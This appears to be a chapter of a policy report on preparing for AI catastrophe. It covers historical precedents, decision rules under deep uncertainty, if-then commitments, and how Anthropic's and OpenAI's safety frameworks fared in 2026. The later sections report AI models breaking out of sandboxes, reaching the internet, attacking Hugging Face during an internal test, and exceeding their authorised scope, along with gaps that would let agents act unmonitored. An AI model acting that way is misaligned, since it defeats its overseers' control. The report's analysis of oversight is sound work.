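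On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. He said physicists might need to withhold some results and that he would send a cable if they reached an agreement. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team concluded the idea had been dropped. In March they published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going.

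Szilard and his friends then won over British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal. Fermi reluctantly delayed his own papers. But the French team refused to stop publishing. They believed in open science, expected that someone else would publish first, and doubted that anybody could keep the papers from Germany. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. Weart writes that they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

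Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, studied Szilard's campaign in 2015 to see what it could teach people preparing for AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her main conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them. She concluded that Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print until Joliot's team published a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, which led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

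MIRI reports that Szilard's work probably slowed the German programme, but this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein also organised a letter to President Roosevelt that led to a government committee on uranium, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

The case strongly supports the premise that protection takes time. Although the first bomb came more than six years after the discovery of fission, Szilard had only about two months to organise secrecy before the French published their first result. Befriending leading physicists in several countries and agreeing on who would contact whom would have been useful even before anyone knew which element to use. Ord recommends this kind of flexible early work.

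The case also supports the critics. Until 1939 Szilard was working on mechanisms that would have failed, so his colleagues had a reasonable objection to acting on them. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the United States to build its own. The forum post *Are you really in a race?* argues from this that people should find out whether a competitor is really close before racing against it, and be careful when others insist on secrecy. An AI company or government that exaggerated a rival's progress could make the world more dangerous in the name of preparation. Ord (2022) thinks the history of the bomb can provide useful hints, but warns against assuming that other technologies will follow the same course.

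### The Asilomar conference

In the 1970s biologists did some of what the physicists had failed to do. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) begins with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In 1972 Berg's team combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the new DNA back into the bacterium, but a colleague worried that this might create a germ that spread cancer, and Berg stopped.

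A year later, a new technique made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to pause some kinds of experiment, and they all did. The following February, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California. They ended the pause, recommended stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and ruled out a few experiments for the time being. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, this led to official guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976.

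The danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace reports that scientists still disagree over whether their predecessors should have realised this from the information they had. It can be reasonable to guard against a harm that has only a small chance of occurring, even if it never occurs.

Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to pause and follow rules, but it can't show that the rules would have prevented a disaster. Grace considers what would have happened if the organisms had been dangerous. Suppose one escapes about once a month, and precautions halve that rate. The precautions prevent half the harm if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but if an escape destroys civilisation, they delay that by only about a month. The same precautions can therefore prevent a far smaller share of the loss (*r* in the earlier calculation) when the harm is irreversible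 than when it is minor.

Asilomar is also a poor example of planning far ahead. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers that were five or more years away. Critics of early planning can reasonably say that Asilomar worked because the scientists waited until the problem was concrete. But the scientists didn't wait for proof, since they paused before anyone had been harmed.

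The false alarm did fairly little harm. The pause lasted seven months and covered only some kinds of experiment, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines as scientists learned more. The precautions also improved laboratory safety at a time when many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microorganisms properly. However, Baltimore thinks that worry about engineered germs probably drew attention away from natural ones, which remained more promising as weapons.

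AI developers would find it harder to repeat this. The NIH could require laboratories to follow the guidelines in return for funding, but leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. The biologists also had a strong reason to cooperate, because they feared the government would impose worse rules if they didn't write their own. AI companies may have a similar incentive, but only if they believe governments are prepared to act.

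## Choosing a plan when the probabilities are unknown

The comparison between acting now and waiting depended on how likely the danger is to be real and how likely a warning is to come in time. Nobody can calculate either probability for an AI takeover, and experts' estimates are too far apart for an average to mean much. Planners in defence and climate policy have faced the same problem and have developed ways to choose a plan without first agreeing on the probabilities.

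### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

A company that insures a million cars doesn't know which drivers will crash, but it can estimate from past claims how many will. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed using the word "risk" only for uncertainty that people can calculate this way. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how probable different events are, or how to value the possible outcomes.

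People disagree about AI in all three ways. Soares and Carlsmith have different models of how a takeover would unfold, estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from less than 0.1% to 95%, and at least one safety leader doubts that permanent disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad.

Treating deep uncertainty as ordinary risk can be expensive. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most forecasts of its passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Twenty years later, the tunnel still carried fewer people than predicted. More data on rail travel would not have corrected the forecasts, because the forecasters had misunderstood the market.

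### Three rules for one decision

Suppose a government can wait, prepare, or halt work on more advanced AI. The losses below are invented and include the harm AI does and the cost of the policy.

| | Benign future | Trouble with warning | Sudden trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Prepare | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Halt | 50 | 45 | 20 |

Halting loses 50 in the benign future because people give up the benefits of better AI for nothing. It is the best option only if trouble comes suddenly.

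The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss. The government gives each future a weight, multiplies each loss by the weight of its future, and adds up the results. With weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, the expected loss from preparing is

0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.05 × 60 = 9.25,

compared with 11 for waiting and 47.75 for halting. With weights of 95%, 4% and 1%, waiting is best, at 2.6 compared with 5.95 for preparing. Two ministers could therefore agree that AI will probably be fine and still reach opposite decisions. Halting is never the best choice by this rule unless sudden trouble has a probability above about 43%.

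A government that doesn't trust any estimate of the probabilities can choose the option whose worst possible loss is smallest, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald. Or it can follow another statistician, Leonard Savage, and choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss from the option that would have been best in the future that occurs.

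| | Worst loss | Regret if benign | Regret if trouble with warning | Regret if sudden trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 25 | 80 |
| Prepare | 60 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

The government should halt under the worst-loss rule, because halting limits its loss to 50 at most. It should prepare under the regret rule, because preparing limits its regret to 40 at most.

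Each rule depends on an assumption that someone could reject. Expected loss makes sense only if the weights are better than guesses and the government is willing to accept a small chance of ruin for a good average. The worst-loss rule ignores how likely each future is, as if an opponent would choose the worst one for whichever plan the government picked. The choice can then depend on a small difference in loss between two very different outcomes. Here the government halts because the loss is 50 from a needless halt and 60 from sudden trouble after preparation. If the loss from a needless halt were 61, the rule would imply that it should prepare instead, regardless of how likely sudden trouble was.

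The regret rule assumes that a government should judge itself against what it could have done with perfect foresight. Oddly, this means that adding an option the government would reject can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose the government could also dismantle its existing AI systems, at a loss of 70 in either of the first two futures and no loss in the third. Dismantling has a greatest regret of 70, so the government would not choose it. But the greatest regret from preparing rises to 60, because dismantling would have avoided all of the loss from sudden trouble. The greatest regret from halting stays at 50, so the government should now halt.

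Avoiding weights doesn't remove judgements of probability either, because someone has to decide which futures belong in the table. Suppose a halt could let a hostile country take the lead, causing a loss of 200. If the government added that future, the worst-loss rule would no longer favour halting, but leaving it out would in effect treat it as too unlikely to matter.

### The precautionary principle

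The worst-loss rule resembles strong versions of the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law. These versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

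The mild version rules out lack of proof of danger as a reason to wait, but it doesn't settle which measures are cost-effective. The strong version appears to settle that question, since nobody has shown that superintelligent AI would be safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle can't guide anyone, because precautions carry dangers of their own. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air. A regulator who demands more tests of a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves others untreated in the meantime. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on whichever danger comes most easily to mind.

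A halt to AI development would also harm people if it delayed medical advances. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies other harms that are easy to miss. Badly designed rules could restrict AI tools that defend computer networks, and nobody can count the discoveries missed because research was never attempted. These harms are spread over many people and appear late, so they attract less attention than a vivid disaster.

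Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that considers only one side's dangers, but it doesn't show that the dangers on both sides are equal. Deaths during a delay are irreversible, but humanity can resume its research after a halt, whereas it cannot recover from extinction. Sunstein allows for this difference with a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle". When nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe, he thinks it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case, as long as the precautions aren't too burdensome and don't create comparable dangers. By that standard, preparing is much easier to justify than halting.

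### Robust decision making

Some researchers at RAND had built computer models of combat. In 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined because they thought the models were useful for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered how anyone could learn from a model whose predictions they couldn't trust.

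Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later developed an answer called robust decision making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its purpose as producing better decisions, not better predictions. A conventional analysis begins by seeking agreement on the probabilities and then ranks the options. In robust decision making, analysts begin with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. Their goal is a robust plan, one that does acceptably across many possible futures even if it isn't the best in any of them. The method has five steps:

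1. The people involved list their goals, the available measures, the things they are unsure about and the ways these might be connected.
2. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures.
3. They look for the combinations of conditions that separate the futures where a plan succeeds from those where it fails.
4. They work out what each plan gives up, and how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another plan became the better choice.
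5. They design a new plan to repair the weaknesses and test it in the same way.

An early study by David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly new technology would become cheaper and how companies would learn about it. They generated 1,611 futures that all matched the previous fifty years of economic history but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. A combination of taxes and subsidies was the robust choice.

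The invented table can also illustrate the later steps. Preparing does worst when trouble is sudden, so the government might add a rehearsed emergency halt to that plan. Suppose this changes the plan's losses from 5, 15 and 60 to 8, 16 and 35. The new plan has a worst loss of 35 and a greatest regret of 15, which makes it the best choice by both rules that use no weights, although it isn't the best choice in any single future. If trouble with warning has a 15% chance, the new plan also has a smaller expected loss than ordinary preparation when sudden trouble is more than about 10% likely. Ministers would then only have to discuss whether sudden trouble is more likely than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

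The method is harder to apply to AI than it was in the climate study. Robalino and Lempert could discard any simulated future that didn't fit fifty years of economic data. Nobody has data on AI takeovers that could rule out futures this way, so an analyst could generate thousands of futures that all contained the same mistake. A plan that succeeded in 90% of them would not have a 90% chance of success, because the percentage would depend on which futures the analyst included.

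### Plans that change with the evidence

Robust plans are often adaptive, which means that they specify actions to take now, signs to watch for, and actions to take if those signs appear. One way to write such a plan comes from RAND's work for the United States Army after the Cold War. Planners look for load-bearing assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then consider how to make each assumption more likely to hold, how to limit the damage if it doesn't, and what would show that it is failing.

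For example, a government's plan might assume that AI companies can shut down their own agents within an hour. The government could make this more likely by requiring regular shutdown drills. It could also arrange in advance for hosting firms to suspend suspicious accounts, which would limit the damage if a shutdown took longer. If a drill took six hours, that would suggest the assumption was wrong, and the government could require companies to run fewer agents until they fixed the problem.

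Warning signs can also mislead. Suppose 5% of models of a certain type are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. Such an alarm would justify a closer investigation, but an automatic nationwide halt would be a mistake about two times out of three.

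Sarma and colleagues recommend setting clear triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks by itself, or AI carrying out more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying a fixed response to these triggers. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People found it hard to specify thresholds in advance, and argued about what the thresholds meant once AI had crossed them.

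This fairly describes what has happened, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If people tend to explain away a warning sign when it appears, they may need to commit to a response beforehand.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated danger sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An AI developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

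Karnofsky's main example involves someone with a university education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The danger sign is a model that could give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that does catastrophic damage. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably denies such help even to a determined user, and would have to store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them.

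The ideal test would require volunteers to make and release a weapon, so developers have to use substitutes. They can ask novices to complete harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the difficult parts of making a weapon, much as in the 2025 trial. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI and advise novices by text message, which shows where advice helps most. The quickest tests are sets of questions that are easier than advising a real attacker. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a dangerous adviser, but one that does well may or may not be. These tests therefore become less useful as models improve, and the developer has to run slower ones or apply the protections anyway.

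A test can also miss abilities that appear when someone gives the model better instructions or more tools. Karnofsky accepts that nobody can ever completely rule out a dangerous capability. He suggests leaving a margin, so that the protections apply when a model comes close to the capability.

The main attraction of these commitments is that people can agree on them without agreeing about the future. Someone who thinks AI won't be able to give such advice for decades expects the promise to require little more than the tests, while someone who thinks it will happen next year expects strong protections by then. The seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence before strict rules also wanted a blueprint that matched possible conditions, such as a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. The news site Transformer pointed out that this blueprint closely resembles an if-then commitment.

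Karnofsky doubts that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thinks regulation will eventually have to replace them. In the meantime, he suggests that a company could include an escape clause that lets it abandon its promise if a competitor that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes the promise easier to give, but it also removes the protection during a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

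*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what people might have promised in 2020 if they had thought of if-then commitments then. They might have agreed to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that AI models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. This argument relies on hindsight, since the danger signs were chosen by someone who already knew what had happened. "What looks like deceptive behaviour" is also so broad that it could include trivial cases. But the post identifies a real problem. A danger sign that seemed alarming in advance can come to seem normal if it arrives gradually and no disaster follows.

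### Preparing without choosing a forecast

Sarma and colleagues used language models to write most of their text, which RAND's staff then checked and revised. They divide policies by how much their usefulness depends on when artificial general intelligence arrives. Technical expertise in government, forums for international coordination and the ability to test AI systems would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2050, so governments should invest in them first. Other policies make sense only if powerful AI is close, such as strict safety requirements in the near future, or only if it isn't, such as waiting to help workers adjust.

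They also recommend different triggers for different policies. Security measures should take effect when a model shows a dangerous capability, even if the model hasn't been released. Help for workers can begin after job losses occur, but only if the government has spent the preceding years building up its unemployment insurance and retraining programmes.

Their advice to keep supporting American AI research whatever the forecasts is less obviously robust. It would work well if the main danger is falling behind, but could make things worse if the race itself causes the disaster, as Rendall and colleagues fear. In another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) avoid betting on either view. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence,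 whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

A government can also plan around the capabilities it would need in a crisis. This approach, called capability-based planning, is common in defence. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. The paper gives the example of the United Kingdom, which had influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country had not planned for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. A more general ability to trace infections might have helped with either disease.

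They first divide AI crises into loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they ask three either-or questions, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for scenarios that fit each of the eight combinations of answers. This is meant to keep them from concentrating on one kind of disaster, as American disaster planners did in one national set of scenarios, where 12 of the 15 were about terrorism.

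Mengesha and colleagues then ask, for each government capability in each scenario, whether it is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether there is a substitute, how much it would help, and what harm it would do. They can then apply five decision rules to the answers. For example, one rule counts the scenarios where a capability would help without doing severe harm, and another counts only the capabilities that would change the course of the crisis.

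Mobilising institutions and taking joint international action ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. Counting only decisive measures changed the order. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%, the most of any capability. Loss-of-control crises were especially demanding and needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would work only 28% of the time.

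These results are very preliminary. The team identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and relied on its own judgement instead of a panel of experts. The team suggests that a government could start preparing before choosing a decision rule, because most rules gave similar rankings. But four of the five rules use the same minimum standard of effectiveness, so some of this agreement comes from how the team defined the rules. The ranking changed under the fifth rule, which has a higher standard.

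Two of the team's recommendations make sense even if the rankings are wrong, because they require few resources. Governments could decide now which institution would lead the response to each kind of AI crisis. They could also check whether they have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Governments built similar networks of contacts during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they already needed them.

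### Resilience or prevention?

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that would still be useful if their assumptions were wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They say governments should favour building the ability to withstand harm and recover from it (resilience) over keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted organisations (nonproliferation).

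They argue that nonproliferation concentrates power, and that it is brittle because it may fail completely once one capable model escapes. Defences close to the target aren't brittle in this way. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and public health systems that detect outbreaks early work against both natural and engineered diseases. After a series of RAND crisis exercises, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026, *Infinite Potential*) recommended better biological surveillance and early warning, along with efforts to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities.

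Suppose restrictions on AI prevent 90% of the harm from attacks unless a powerful model leaks, in which case they prevent none. If the chance of a leak is 50%, they prevent 45% of the harm on average. Resilience that halves the harm in either case prevents 50%, which is slightly better. But using both prevents 95% of the harm without a leak and 50% with one, or 72.5% on average. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions are brittle, their brittleness is a reason to add other defences, not necessarily to give up the restrictions.

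Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that restrictions have costs, including less competition and fewer outside researchers able to study the models. That reply is strong where recovery is possible, as it is after most cyberattacks, but much weaker for a takeover or human extinction, because there might be nobody able to recover. They regard catastrophic misalignment as highly speculative and expect people to keep control while AI spreads slowly, so their preference for resilience depends partly on a disputed forecast of how AI will develop.

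### Preparations that help in several scenarios

The ratings below are rough judgements of five possible preparations against the mechanisms of each scenario. "Screening" means checking orders for dangerous materials such as synthetic DNA. "Checks on command" are rules that prevent one person or a small group from controlling powerful AI alone.

| Scenario | Incident reporting | Security of model weights | Ability to pause | Screening | Checks on command |
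|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Strong | Strong | Strong | Little | Little |
| AI takeover | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Gradual disempowerment | Little | Little | Some | Little | Some |
| Biological attack | Some | Strong | Some | Strong | Little |
| Cyberattack | Strong | Strong | Some | Little | Little |
| Seizure of power by people | Some | Some | Some | Little | Strong |
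| War between states | Some | Some | Some | Little | Some |

Protecting the weights makes it harder for anyone to steal a model and for the model to copy itself, and Karnofsky thinks it would probably also help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. It offers less protection against a system like the fictional Agent-4, which has a trusted position inside the company, or against a chief executive who is planning a coup. Its effect on the risk of war is uncertain, because it could keep a rival from gaining a stolen model but could also frighten that rival by securing the developer's lead.

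The ability to pause is useful in every row, but how useful depends on who can order the pause and whether they act in time. A pause can't recall weights that a company has already published, and it would do little against a coup if the plotters controlled the decision to pause. Having the ability also has a much smaller downside than using it. In the invented example, a needless halt caused a loss of 50, while the rehearsed emergency halt added only 3 to the loss from preparing in the benign future.

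Counting how many scenarios a measure helps in is a poor way to set a budget, because it treats every scenario as equally likely and equally bad. DNA screening helps in only two, but someone who thinks an engineered disease is by far the greatest danger should still fund screening first.

Gradual disempowerment has no strong entry in the table. It may never produce an incident to report, and the people who could order a pause might see no reason to. Karnofsky considers if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small events. An adaptive plan could still track measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A government might agree to review its policies when that share reached 20%, while it still employed enough people who could make the decisions themselves.

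## How plans made in advance have fared

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for what they would do if their models became dangerous in particular ways. Some of the danger signs in those plans have since appeared. A plan of this kind has worked if the company wrote down a measure in advance, did not rewrite it as the sign approached, took it when the sign appeared, and would not have done so without the plan.

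### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 from if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated capability, the company had to move up to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what much stronger models would require. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

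Anthropic activated ASL-3 that same month. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement of a later version, Anthropic (2026) says it often could not tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. This was consistent with its rules, which since October 2024 had required it to show that a model was well short of the threshold. The plan worked here. Anthropic had described the safeguards beforehand, doubt was enough to trigger them, and the company developed better classifiers to comply.

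Other parts of the policy changed as models improved. The 2023 version made the ability to replicate autonomously a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability didn't call for ASL-3, so it changed the trigger to a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic (2026) also reports on its website that it finished one round of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

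In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. According to its launch announcement, it activated ASL-3 eight days later. Anthropic made the change because it reasoned that a biological catastrophe was more likely if many people had access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a wording that defeats the safeguards) could give them that access more easily than theft by one of a few employees could.

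Each change had a plausible reason, and Anthropic also added thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. But the company itself decided when its rules were too strict, sometimes just before they would have applied.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update yet.

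Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The promise to delay now applies only in certain situations, all involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay if its safeguards fall short? |
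|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor with weak or unknown safeguards | No |

The last row works like the escape clause Karnofsky suggested. It may also describe the most common situation, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and outsiders can't easily check a company's safeguards.

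Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Suppose, with invented figures, that one careful company adds 1 unit of risk a year and two careless ones add 3 each. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from 7 units to 6. The pause raises the total only if the other two then increase their own risk by more than a sixth. They might do so because they win its customers or no longer feel pressure to match its safeguards, but that claim needs evidence.

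Anthropic also found the evidence on danger less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so these tests no longer settle how high the risk is, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Governments have acted slowly, and some of the protections Anthropic had in mind for later levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that says protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

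Critics reply that the promise mattered because it was supposed to hold under pressure. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied to stop him steering towards the Sirens. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He does credit the old policy with improving safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

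The critics are right about the pledge. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to pause to keep it. In its favour, Anthropic withdrew it openly, and a promise it expected to break would have given false reassurance.

The new version requires Anthropic to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and, in some cases, to have it publicly reviewed by outside experts with no financial interest in the company. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the safety goals in its new public roadmap, although it describes these goals as non-binding. The same month it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is a much weaker assurance than a duty to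 pause.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

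- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company acted without waiting for proof. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it applied its strictest security to work on Astra and began monitoring every run in which the model used tools. OpenAI kept many training and evaluation jobs on hold until it could move them to better protected systems.

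Further tests removed most of the doubt when Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release as GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

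OpenAI had written the rule more than a year earlier, applied it without waiting for certainty, and changed both the development and the release of the model. Critics of voluntary plans might have expected less. The weak point is the standard, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient, with advice from a group of its own leaders.

In tests that tried to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards that might catch them, but the calculation shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

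A framework also depends on the people who apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra finding. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Which pauses followed a rule

OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times between July and October 2026. Its own accounts give these reasons:

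| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Response to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models intended for release | Response to the intrusion, while OpenAI strengthened its systems |
| Holding the largest planned training run until 28 August | New security and alignment requirements, prompted by the intrusion and by Astra's abilities |
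| Extra restrictions on Astra from 7 August | The existing rule for Critical models |
| Eleven-day pause in training and internal use of frontier models, ending on 1 October | Response to a research model that reached the internet |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety standards that OpenAI had tightened since July |

Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a threshold OpenAI had set before 2026. The broadest pauses were improvised after something went wrong.

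The framework focused on what a model could do and whether OpenAI should release it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside the company. OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap, because it covered the runs OpenAI thought most dangerous but not every run in which a model could use tools. Astra played no part in the attack, so even a perfect response to Astra's abilities would not have prevented it.

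Some of the improvised measures have since become rules. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff on call let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

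The new rules did not prevent another failure in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident. During the pause that followed, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, but OpenAI found no route they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

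The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

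GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case, because OpenAI held it back before release rather than after an accident. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had targeted surrounding systems 56% of the time, while the first Astra never had. A good result for one model evidently does not carry over to its successor, so the company has to test each new model and be willing to act on the results.

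### Developments since October

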